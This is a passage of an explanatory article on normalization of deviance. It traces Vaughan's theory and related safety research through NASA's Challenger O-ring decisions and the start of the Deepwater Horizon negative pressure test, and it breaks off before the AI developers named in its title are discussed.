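# Normalization of deviance and ignored early warnings: Challenger, Deepwater Horizon, the 737 MAX and AI developers

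## What is normalization of deviance?

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization gradually comes to accept a condition that its own standards once ruled out, because nothing terrible has happened yet. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in 1996 in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a study of how the US space agency NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Safety specialists have since applied it to refineries, hospitals and cockpits. The 2010 blowout of the well beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 also left records detailed enough to test the idea. It may also apply to the companies now building the most capable AI systems, where the outcome is not yet known.

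In sociology, deviance means behavior that violates a group's norms, so one group can find an act deviant that another finds ordinary. Vaughan used the word in that sense but applied it first to hardware. Shuttles kept coming back with an anomaly, an observation that departs from what the design, test or procedure predicted. The engineers and managers in charge of the part first treated it as a technical deviation, then decided that it was within the normal range, and finally officially labeled it an acceptable risk. *Normalization of Deviance*, by the pilot James Albright, quotes the central passage from her book, in which the group turns evidence that "deviated from an acceptable standard" into the new standard.

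Pilots tend to use the term for the behavior of people rather than parts. Albright's example is the crew of a business jet that crashed in 2014, who had skipped the flight control check on 98 percent of their previous 175 takeoffs. The drift is similar, but that crew ignored a rule that remained in force, whereas Vaughan's engineers openly changed the standard in signed documents and then followed it.

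### The cycle

Vaughan reconstructed nearly a decade of decisions about the shuttle's booster rockets. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004) she recalls finding a sequence of five steps that repeated launch after launch:

1. An inspection turns up a sign of potential danger.
2. Officials acknowledge the danger formally.
3. Engineers review the evidence, with tests and calculations.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
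5. The organization launches again.

The last step leads back to the first, because accepting the risk sets a numerical standard and a safe return makes that standard a precedent for the next review. Vaughan therefore thinks the first acceptance matters most, since it comes when everyone still expects no damage. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), an article for wildland fire crews, she quotes a NASA manager as saying "You can't go back" once the first anomaly has been accepted.

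A hypothetical example shows how the standard moves. Engineers design a dam to let no water through. After the first filling, they measure seepage of 4 liters a minute. They log the problem, calculate that the dam could withstand 12 liters a minute, sign off with a threefold safety margin, and fill the reservoir again the next year.

| Filling | Seepage (liters a minute) | Highest level already accepted | Calculated limit | Decision |
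|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 12 | Accept |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 | Accept |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 12 | Accept |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 20, after recalculation | Accept |
| 5 | 19 | 13 | 20 | Accept |

At the fourth filling, the reading passes the old limit. The dam has already held at 9 liters a minute without trouble, so the engineers revise their assumptions and set a new limit of 20. After the first year, each reading is at most 50 percent higher than the last accepted one. By the fifth year, the owners accept 19 liters a minute from a dam that should leak nothing, and their margin has shrunk from a factor of three to about 5 percent. If they had measured 19 after the first filling, they would have drained the reservoir. Vaughan makes the same point about the boosters in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, arguing that the engineers would have had a signal strong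 enough to shake their belief if the damage had come all at once, or on every flight from a common cause.

Nobody in the example is being stupid. Engineers have to revise their expectations when a machine behaves differently from the drawings, and most of the time that is learning. But holding at 9 shows only that 9 did not break the dam, and no one has found out why it leaks. A dam with a one-in-ten chance of failing at each filling would still survive five fillings 59 percent of the time. Vaughan describes NASA's engineers as being in a similar position, knowing that the boosters were working but not why they worked as they did.

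Vaughan calls the gradual acceptance of anomalies "part of all change." If she is right, finding the cycle in an organization does not by itself show that a disaster is coming. It also matters whether the reviews led to any new understanding of the hazard or only produced a new number.

### Why nobody stops it

Part of the answer is how warnings arrive. Vaughan sorts the ones NASA received into mixed, weak and routine signals. At the dam, a mixed signal would be a bad reading followed by a repair and two good years, which convince everyone that the repair worked. A weak signal would be heavy seepage just after an earthquake, which the engineers attribute to a freak event. A routine signal would be seepage that appears at every filling, at about the rate the engineers forecast, so that they start to take it as proof that they understand the dam.

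Production pressure, the pressure from schedule, cost or rivals to keep work moving, also plays a part. Vaughan argues that it influenced both managers and engineers before any conscious choice, which is less obvious than managers overruling engineers, the usual story. Engineers learn in training and on the job that safety competes with cost and time, and they regard compromise as ordinary professional conduct. NASA's staff also had to produce rigorous numbers and correct paperwork. Because of the demand for numbers, an engineer with a bad feeling but no data could not hold up a launch. The paperwork reassured people, because anyone who had followed every procedure could believe that he had done everything possible for safety.

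Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" to explain why the people whose job was to check didn't catch the problem. Division of labor and reporting lines keep people from knowing what others know, even though no one is hiding it. People in one department can't see the work done in another, and specialists write in technical language that outsiders can't evaluate. Rules that send every document to more people can leave each reader knowing less, because no one reads everything, and executive summaries leave out doubts along with details. Vaughan found that in NASA's launch reviews, thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

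The reviewers also relied on the people they were reviewing for all their facts. They challenged the analysis aggressively but had no independent source to check it against. Everyone at the agency knew that the anomaly existed, but people higher up did not learn how serious it was. The engineers closest to it had already settled that question among themselves.

### Rule-breaking, groupthink and negligence

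Vaughan originally wanted to write about a case of organizational misconduct, and NASA seemed to have supplied "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind," as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Research on corporate crime often describes such "amoral calculators", managers who knowingly break a rule when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Some managers do act this way. Vaughan cites executives in a famous price-fixing case who admitted they knew they were breaking the law, and Ford documents that compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto with the value of the lives that would otherwise be lost. But the model works less well as a general theory. She also cites Peter Grabosky, who examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

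Her own case for misconduct failed in its thirteenth month, when she looked up the rules behind the three most controversial violations alleged against NASA's managers and found that the managers had obeyed them. When they "waived" a launch restriction, for instance, they were completing a formal procedure with an extra review and a signature. She concluded that the disaster was caused by mistake rather than misconduct, which contradicted the presidential commission that had investigated it.

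The distinction depends on what people believed when they decided. A heavier penalty may stop someone who knows about the danger and accepts it for the gain, but it will do little to stop people who sincerely think that what they are doing is safe. The boundary can blur, and Vaughan herself thinks that normalization helps to explain how respectable employees drift into real misconduct. Roger Boisjoly, the contractor engineer who fought hardest against the Challenger launch, objected to her account, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." His objection has merit, because an explanation based on conformity does little to account for the people who did object, or for those who chose not to listen to them.

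Groupthink, a term popularized by the psychologist Irving Janis, is the tendency of people in a close-knit group to suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. According to Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster*, it was the dominant explanation of the accident until Vaughan's book came out. Janis was concerned with the dynamics of a particular group, whereas Vaughan describes a pattern that persisted for years despite staff changes and reviews that NASA had designed to be adversarial. The standard remedy for groupthink is to appoint someone to argue the other side, but NASA already had whole panels of such people, and structural secrecy made them less effective.

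Normalization of deviance differs from simple negligence, which is a failure to take proper care, such as not inspecting a dam or not recording the inspection. In a chapter for a NASA volume on space history (2006), Vaughan considers complacency, negligence, ignorance, poor training, fatigue and carelessness as explanations of why the agency kept flying, and rejects them all. An organization that normalizes a deviation inspects it, measures it, debates it and signs off on it. The process is hard to catch from outside because an auditor who checks whether people followed the procedure will find that they did.

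### Related theories and the dispute over prevention

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, had described a similar pattern two decades earlier. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976) compared the public inquiries into three disasters and found common features, including rigid institutional beliefs, distracting side issues and neglected complaints from outsiders. His book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) gave the name "incubation period" to the time before a disaster when warnings accumulate unrecognized.

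The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain technologies will produce catastrophes however well people run them. He meant systems where small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured everyday work as movement within limits on cost, workload and safety. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he described how managers try to keep costs down and workers try to avoid needless effort, and how both pressures push work toward the limit of safe operation. He wrote in the caption to his diagram of these limits, reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), that behavior under strong gradients "will very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance."

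Scott Snook, a US Army officer turned organizational scholar, studied how American fighter jets came to shoot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), he used the term practical drift for the process in which each unit adapts written procedures to its own daily work until its practice no longer matches them. Nobody notices the mismatch until a rare situation requires the units to act together. Practical drift needs no official decision, whereas every step of the process Vaughan described involves one.

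These writers disagree about whether anyone can prevent such accidents. Perrow, the most pessimistic, argued that extra safeguards add complexity, and he recommended abandoning the worst technologies. Rasmussen expected the pressures to be permanent and put his hope in making the boundary visible to the people working near it. Snook's account is less hopeful, because every local adaptation works well until the day it matters. Vaughan is more hopeful in *System Effects*, where she argues that NASA's accidents had patterned rather than random causes, so the agency might have avoided them. She adds in the NASA volume that a long incubation period gives people more chances to step in. But she does not think anyone can prevent every accident, and in her article for firefighters she warned that a mistake like NASA's could happen in any organization, even under the best conditions.

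In the same NASA volume, a chapter by the political scientist Todd La Porte describes high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous technology for long periods with very few disasters. He credits them with technical skill, backup capacity, decentralized decisions and an unusual willingness to reward people who report errors. He concedes that researchers understand least how to sustain those habits over decades.

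The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of accident in mind. Perrow's typical case unfolds in minutes, through an interaction no one had imagined, while Vaughan's left several years of documents. The harder disagreement is over whether anyone inside the organization could have identified the dangerous anomaly at the time. When Vaughan looked beyond the boosters, she found the words "acceptable risk" on charts for other shuttle components throughout the program, and more than 700 parts were in the same failure-severity category as the boosters. Almost none of them ever destroyed a shuttle. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, makes the fatal item on such a list look far more conspicuous than it was.

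### Four terms from AI

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. Its safety framework is its published rules for testing those models and responding when they become dangerous. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

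## Why did NASA keep flying shuttles with seals it knew were damaged?

NASA lost Challenger because hot gas burned through a joint in the shuttle's right-hand booster rocket. The Rogers Commission ruled out every other part of the vehicle as the cause in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). NASA engineers had objected to the joint's design since 1977, and by January 1986 inspectors had found signs of hot gas or heat at the booster joints' seals after 14 of the 24 completed flights. At each stage the people in charge had a technical argument for continuing to fly, and some of those arguments were reasonable.

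### The joint and its two seals

Each booster was a steel tube filled with solid fuel. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, made it in segments in Utah, and crews in Florida stacked them, connecting them at three "field joints." At each joint, a lip on the upper segment fit into a U-shaped channel on the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each a quarter of an inch thick and nearly 38 feet around, sealed the gap, and putty on the inside shielded them from the heat.

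The seal depended on pressure. When the motor lit, hot gas would push against the putty, the putty would compress the air in front of it, and the air would drive the primary O-ring into the gap. If that ring leaked, the pressure would push the secondary ring behind it into place. All of this had to happen in a fraction of a second. Another pair of rings sealed the joint at the nozzle.

If the joint worked this way, hot gas would never touch the rubber, so the original standard allowed no damage. Thiokol had adapted the joint from the Titan III, a reliable Air Force rocket, but had lengthened the lip to fit a second ring. The longer lip bent more easily. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA's evaluators had ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design. NASA chose it anyway because its bid was the cheapest and the agency thought the technical faults would be easy to correct.

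### From no damage to acceptable damage

In 1977 Thiokol tested a booster case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The pressure bent the lip and the channel of the joint apart by as much as 0.052 inch, though Thiokol's engineers had expected it to squeeze the joint shut. They called this effect joint rotation. It meant that the rings would have to spring outward to follow the moving metal. Thiokol doubted that this mattered much and scheduled no further tests of it.

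Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA, disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos for his branch chief. The first warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The Commission found no reply to the second, and Thiokol apparently never received either memo. NASA settled for larger rings and thicker shims.

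In 1980 NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R", which meant that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. According to the same entry, nobody knew whether that backup, a secondary ring, would seal once the motor had passed 40 percent of its maximum pressure. NASA had originally required a joint that closed under pressure, but before the first launch it accepted one that opened and whose backup might not work.

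The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with 0.053 inch burned out of a primary ring. No recovered field joint ever showed deeper erosion of its primary ring. By the original standard this was a design failure, but Thiokol traced it to small holes in the putty, which had focused a jet of gas on one spot, so it was treated as a putty defect on one flight. Marshall gave the problem no tracking number, and nobody raised it at the review before the next launch.

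After further tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that Ray had been right about the secondary ring. On 17 December they changed the rating to Criticality 1, meaning that a leak past the primary ring alone could kill the crew. Program rules required such a system to survive any single failure, so NASA needed a waiver to keep flying. Headquarters signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch, lowering the formal standard from two working seals to one.

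In practice, many people still assumed the joint had two working seals. Glynn Lunney, who had managed the shuttle program in Houston, told the Commission he had assumed the backup would work except when manufacturing tolerances added up badly. Some paperwork at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R, meaning it had a backup, long after it had been reclassified.

Erosion returned in February 1984, and this time Thiokol analyzed it. Its engineers calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch missing still held about three times the motor's pressure. Headquarters approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The standard had moved from zero erosion to 0.090 inch, with a margin of about 5 percent. A later test with 0.125 inch missing made the margin look larger. But these figures applied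 only to a ring that had already sealed. Gas would keep flowing past a ring that never sealed and remove much more rubber.

The leak check made the damage worse. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to confirm that they sealed. At low pressure the putty could hold the air back and hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the pressure in the field joints from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty. Field joints had shown damage on one of the first nine flights, compared with six of the next 15. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, agreed under questioning that the check could cause the holes that caused the erosion. He and Thiokol kept the higher pressure because they thought an undetected bad seal was the greater danger. That choice was defensible, but it also let them attribute the damage to something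 other than the rings themselves.

### The warnings of 1985

On 24 January 1985 a shuttle took off after a severe cold spell in Florida, with its O-rings at an estimated 53°F (12°C). For the first time in a field joint, gas blew past a primary ring and heated the secondary one. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the parts, found that the grease between the rings had turned black. Engineers called the gas leak "blow-by". It was worse than the earlier erosion because it showed that the primary ring had been slow to seal.

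Thiokol told Marshall in February that low temperature had made blow-by more likely, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Its 18-page analysis had been cut to a one-page chart by the time it reached the top-level review, and the chart did not mention temperature. The rationale on the chart was "limited exposure and redundancy", although NASA had formally ruled more than two years earlier that the joint had no redundancy. Gas was now allowed to get past the primary ring briefly, whereas previously it had only been allowed to scorch it.

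Boisjoly's colleague Arnold Thompson then compressed an O-ring between two metal plates, separated the plates slightly and timed how long the rubber took to regain contact. At 100°F it never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when he stopped the test after ten minutes. The test did not reproduce a launch, because gas pressure in a real joint would help push the ring into place, but it gave engineers a physical reason to worry about launching in the cold.

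The worst damage up to then occurred in a nozzle joint on 29 April 1985, a mild day. The primary ring never sealed. Gas burned away 0.171 inch of it, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and then burned 0.032 inch out of the secondary ring. Thiokol did not open the joint until 25 June, and NASA had already flown another shuttle by then.

Mulloy responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's definition, this should have stopped flights until engineers had either solved the problem or found good reason to think it would not recur. But he waived it for each of the next six flights. He told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data at the review and checking that it fell within past experience, so in practice the problem had to be discussed but not fixed.

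He justified flying by saying that this joint had passed its leak check at only 100 pounds per square inch, so the putty had probably hidden a faulty seal. From then on, technicians would test the nozzle joints at 200, as they already did the field joints. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, pointed out that damage so far beyond the predicted maximum should have cast doubt on the similar analysis for field joints.

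On 31 July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, that flying without fear of failure had been a mistake. He warned that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and people would die if it failed. He asked for a dedicated team. On 19 August Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on all the seal damage to date. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and recommended speeding up the repair work, but concluded it was safe to keep flying in the meantime.

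Lund set up a team the next day. In October Robert Ebeling, one of its managers, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the team. He came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint, but he told the Commission that he had not said so "to the right people".

In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close problem reports open for more than six months. Brian Russell, another member of the team, drafted a request to close the O-ring reports even though the work was unfinished. When asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger flew, Marshall's tracking system recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy later said that this was a clerical error and that he had rejected the request.

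### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The forecast for the next morning was 26 to 29°F (about −3 to −2°C), and Ebeling called his colleagues together as soon as he heard it. After a preliminary call in the late afternoon, engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida began a longer call at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time.

Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would seal more slowly, and compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. If the primary ring took too long to seal, the joint would already have opened too far for the secondary ring to work. Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

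The NASA managers challenged the evidence. Blow-by had also occurred in October 1985, at 75°F, so it did not seem to depend on temperature. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but that the cold was "away from goodness". Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. Other participants remembered him saying, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the line was out of context but acknowledged that he might have used some of those words.

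George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not go against it. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, also declined to recommend a launch, so at that point Challenger was not going to fly.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol muted its line for about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said they needed to make a management decision. Thompson went to the managers and sketched the joint for them again, then stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly tried showing them photographs of the soot. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers made the decision without polling the engineers.

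The managers had no new evidence about cold. Mason later cited the test showing that a ring could lose 0.125 inch and still seal, which he felt had not come across clearly before. That test concerned erosion, but the engineers were worried that a ring would not seal in time. The managers also reasoned that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed, but NASA had stopped counting that ring as a backup in its official rating in 1982.

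The burden of proof had also moved from those who wanted to launch to those who did not. Lund explained afterward that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall it was ready to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Boisjoly described the same reversal. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible. Five of Challenger's six field joints held, so a proof that cold made the seals fail would have been wrong about most of them.

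Not everyone on the call remembered the burden of proof being reversed. Russell thought the discussion was "very much like a Flight Readiness Review", NASA's standard prelaunch meeting, and Hardy said that nobody in his right mind would accept more risk to save a few hours. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) report both comments in *Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger*, but note that the boosters were certified only down to 40°F. They cannot see how anyone could have called Challenger ready without presuming that it would succeed unless someone proved otherwise. That seems right, whatever the managers thought they were doing, because under the usual burden of proof, not knowing how much colder the boosters could safely go would have been enough to stop the launch.

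While Thiokol's staff in Utah were off the line, the company's representative in Florida, Allan McDonald, raised the 40°F limit. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was still 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because that much fuel would hardly cool even after several hours at 100 below zero. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the tested range.

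At about 11 p.m. Kilminster rejoined the call and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. Around midnight Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program. They discussed ice and the ships that recovered the boosters but did not mention the O-rings.

### What all 24 flights would have shown

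Both sides had spent the evening arguing mainly from two flights, one cold and one warm. The Rogers Commission later plotted joint damage against temperature in two ways. The first graph included only the seven flights with damaged field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. It shows no apparent effect of cold, because those flights are spread over most of the temperature range, four on the cool side and three on the warm side, with multiple incidents at both ends.

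The second graph added the flights without damage, all of which took place at 66°F or above. The table leaves out one warm flight whose boosters sank.

| Joint temperature | Flights inspected | Flights with field-joint damage | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 | 16% |

Judging whether cold is dangerous requires comparing how often cold and warm flights suffer damage. A list of damaged flights is not enough, because it omits the flights without damage. The list has four cold flights and three warm ones, which looks like little difference, but all four cold flights were damaged, compared with only three of the 19 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones about once in 250 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the case, because it tests a pattern that someone had already noticed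 in the data.

All four cold flights came after NASA had raised the pressure of the leak check, so the higher pressure might also explain the difference. Among the 15 flights tested at that pressure, damage was still more common on the cold flights (all four) than on the warm ones (two of 11), though these numbers are small.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, did the calculation properly. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event, *p*, varies with some condition, here the temperature *t*:

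log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *t*

The data determine *a* and *b*, and a negative *b* means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. Flights without damage count as much as the others because they pull the curve down at the warm end. The three statisticians found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They estimated at least a 13 percent chance that a field joint would fail catastrophically at 31°F, the joint temperature when Challenger launched. Waiting for 60°F would have lowered their minimum estimate to 2 percent.

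The estimate for 31°F extrapolates to a temperature 22 degrees colder than any previous flight, so the exact figure is unreliable. Even so, the estimates suggest that the design was already bad, with a 2 percent chance of disaster, and that the cold made it much worse. They also suggest that Challenger could have come home safely. If it had, 31°F would have become the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had launched, and the next engineer to object would have had a weaker case.

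### The dispute over the engineers' charts

Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, blamed the engineers' presentation. In *Visual and Statistical Thinking* (1997), he noted that the 13 charts Thiokol had faxed to NASA gave temperatures for only two of the 24 flights and for four motors tested on the ground. No chart plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. By focusing on blow-by instead of erosion, which was more common, the engineers had also invited the comparison with the warm flight that undermined their case. Tufte thought they had reached the right conclusion but failed to show it. He argued that no one would have dared to launch after seeing the correct graph.

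He also pointed out that two members of the Commission's staff drew the graph of damaged flights after the accident, though statistics teachers often present it as the one that misled the managers. The analysis that night was even less thorough than the graph.

Boisjoly co-wrote the reply, so he was defending his own conduct. Robison and colleagues make three objections to Tufte's graph. The first is that the engineers could not have drawn it. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 and received nothing. This is their best point, and it places the failure with the organizations that did not get the engineers the data, rather than with the engineers' graphics.

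Their second objection is that Tufte measured the wrong thing. He combined erosion, heating and blow-by into one damage score, whereas the engineers feared a ring that never sealed. The engineers could point to jet-black soot over as much as 110 degrees of the joint's circumference on the cold flight, against light gray soot over 30 to 40 degrees on the warm one. That answers the charge of muddled thinking, but the engineers' case still rests on a trend drawn from two flights, which Tufte's critics admit is not a strong argument on its own.

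The third objection, that Tufte mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, doesn't hold up. The Rogers Commission published joint temperatures for every flight, and 22 of Tufte's 24 figures match them. The other two are for flights that had no damage and were at 66°F or above in both sets of figures, so the pattern stays the same.

A better graph would have answered NASA's main objection, which was that temperature made no difference. It might not have stopped the launch, because Mulloy and Hardy also trusted the secondary ring. The reply suggests a deeper reason why Thiokol's case was weak. Several engineers thought that no shuttle should fly at any temperature until the joint was fixed. But NASA had decided in August to keep flying, so they felt unable to raise that again and instead proposed a limit of 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any previous flight. The limit looked arbitrary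 because it was a compromise, made after everyone had already accepted the risk of flying with the faulty joint.

### Did the managers break the rules?

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process. It found that Marshall tended to contain its problems instead of reporting them to higher management, and that Thiokol's management had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer". It concluded that top officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the commission's charge as a failure to prevent a predictable accident. Vaughan found that the managers had followed NASA's rules and sincerely believed that the joint was safe enough.

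The documents give her account considerable support. NASA's 1983 waiver went through Houston and headquarters, and Mulloy had the authority to waive his own launch constraint. The August briefing described every known case of seal damage to headquarters, so the people giving it were probably not trying to hide the hazard. Thiokol's engineers had produced most of the calculations used to judge erosion acceptable. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, within past experience.

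But her finding does not cover everything, because NASA's problem-reporting rules required Marshall to tell Aldrich's office about launch constraints, and Marshall did not. Aldrich also said that headquarters and Marshall had bypassed him with the August briefing, against the documented reporting channels. Mulloy defended his silence on the night of the teleconference by saying that the launch violated no written criterion, so the issue belonged at his level. The launch violated no written criterion partly because nobody had written a temperature limit for the joint.

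When Aldrich, the program manager, went back through Marshall's reports, he found that the booster project had stopped classifying O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that would have alerted him. This fits both accounts, because once the staff had accepted erosion as normal, they could fill in the forms correctly and still keep it from him.

The record contains ample evidence of schedule pressure, but it is hard to show that the pressure caused a particular decision. The Rogers Commission devoted a chapter to it, "Pressures on the System". NASA flew two shuttle missions in 1981, five in 1984 and nine in 1985. Flights were so close together that NASA launched one before Thiokol had opened the damaged joint from another. The August briefing recommended qualifying a second source of putty to protect the schedule. Robison and colleagues estimate that a redesign would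 have grounded the fleet for about two years. None of this shows that a manager expected the joint to fail and launched anyway. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him. The Commission inferred Thiokol's motive from the fact that the company changed its position half an hour after NASA, its customer, objected, without any new data on the effects of cold.

There is some reason to doubt the Commission's claim that better-informed officials would have stopped the launch. Headquarters had heard about the erosion in August and kept flying the shuttle, and the officials who said they would have acted differently were testifying after seven deaths. Still, a contractor's formal objection was a different kind of warning. Hardy had treated it as binding, and the launch director testified that a 53°F limit would have stopped him from launching.

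Vaughan's account best explains the years up to 1984, when engineers and managers mostly agreed that they understood the erosion. It explains less from the summer of 1985, because that agreement had broken down among the people who knew the joint best. By then Boisjoly had predicted deaths in writing and Ebeling wanted to stop shipping motors. The readiness review that cleared Challenger on 15 January 1986 did not mention the O-rings.

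## Why did the Deepwater Horizon crew accept a pressure test that had failed?

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon tested whether a newly cemented oil well in the Gulf of Mexico was sealed. The pressure in one pipe showed that the well was leaking. The crew discussed the reading, repeated the test on a second pipe, and at about 8 p.m. decided that the well had passed. It blew out less than two hours later, and eleven men died. The argument over the test had lasted one evening and involved few people off the rig, unlike the argument over Challenger's seals, which went on for years and reached NASA headquarters.

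BP designed the Macondo well. Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the people on it. Two BP "well site leaders", Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, took turns directing the work.

### What holds the oil back

Oil and gas deep underground are under enough pressure to rush up any open hole that reaches them. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, names three barriers against this: the drilling mud in the well, the cement at the bottom, and the blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves on the seafloor.

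Mud is a dense fluid that keeps oil and gas down by its weight. Drillers calculate the pressure at the bottom of a column of fluid like this:

pressure (psi) = 0.052 × density (pounds per gallon) × depth (feet)

The 0.052 only converts units. A column one inch square and one foot high holds 12 cubic inches, and a US gallon is 231 cubic inches, so the column holds 12/231 of a gallon, or 0.052 gallons.

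BP wanted the Deepwater Horizon to leave so that a cheaper rig could finish the well later. The crew would first have to remove the riser, the mile-long pipe between the rig and the seafloor, along with the mud inside it. BP also planned to replace the top 3,300 feet of mud below the seafloor, so seawater would take the place of mud down to 8,367 feet:

- Mud at 14.0 pounds per gallon: 0.052 × 14.0 × 8,367 = about 6,090 psi
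- Seawater at 8.6 pounds per gallon: 0.052 × 8.6 × 8,367 = about 3,740 psi
- Pressure lost: about 2,350 psi

The commission also gives the mud's density as roughly 14.5, which would make the loss about 2,570 psi, but its estimate of 2,350 psi fits the lower density. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, gives 2,371 psi in *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). Any of these losses would leave the fluid in the well too light to hold back the reservoir, so the cement would have to do it.

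A negative pressure test checks whether the cement can seal the well without the weight of the mud above. The crew deliberately lowers the pressure in the well while they can still restore it. They pump seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud up past the blowout preventer, then close the annular preventer, a rubber ring that seals around the pipe and isolates the well from the weight of the mud above. Next they "bleed" the pipe by opening it at the top until the pressure falls to zero, then close it again. If the well is sealed, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows. If the pressure rises again, fluid is leaking into the well.

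The well had already passed two other pressure tests that day, but neither tested the cement at the bottom. BP had also sent home the contractors who were waiting to examine the cement with acoustic tools, so the negative test was the only direct check of the cement.

### The test, reading by reading

The commission's lawyers reconstructed the evening in their *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), mainly from data that the rig had transmitted to shore.

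| Time | What the crew did | Drill pipe (psi) | Kill line (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:53 p.m. | Closed the annular preventer | 2,325, about 700 too high | 1,250 |
| 4:55 | Bled the drill pipe to 1,250, then opened the kill line to the well | Jumped to 1,400 | Fell to 645 |
| 4:58 | Bled the drill pipe | Fell only to 260, then rose to 1,262 | – |
| 5:26 | Bled the drill pipe again | Fell to 0, then rose to 773 | – |
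| 5:53 | Bled the well through the kill line | Fell to about 0, then rose to 1,400 | Spurted water until closed |
| 7:15 | Watched the open kill line for 30 minutes | 1,400 throughout | 0, no flow |

A leak could have explained the first failure. At about 5:10 the crew saw the fluid level in the riser dropping, because fluid was leaking down past the annular preventer. Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's most senior manager on board, had them tighten the preventer. But the pressure came back twice more after they fixed the leak. At 5:26 about 15 barrels of water came out, whereas a sealed well would have released three to five. Nobody had calculated beforehand how much to expect.

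The kill line is a separate pipe, about three inches wide, that runs from the rig to the blowout preventer. It and the drill pipe led into the same closed well, and both should have been full of seawater, so their pressures at the top should have matched. The Chief Counsel's team compares the pipes to two straws in one glass of water. If the pressures differ, either the fluids in the two paths differ in density or one path is blocked.

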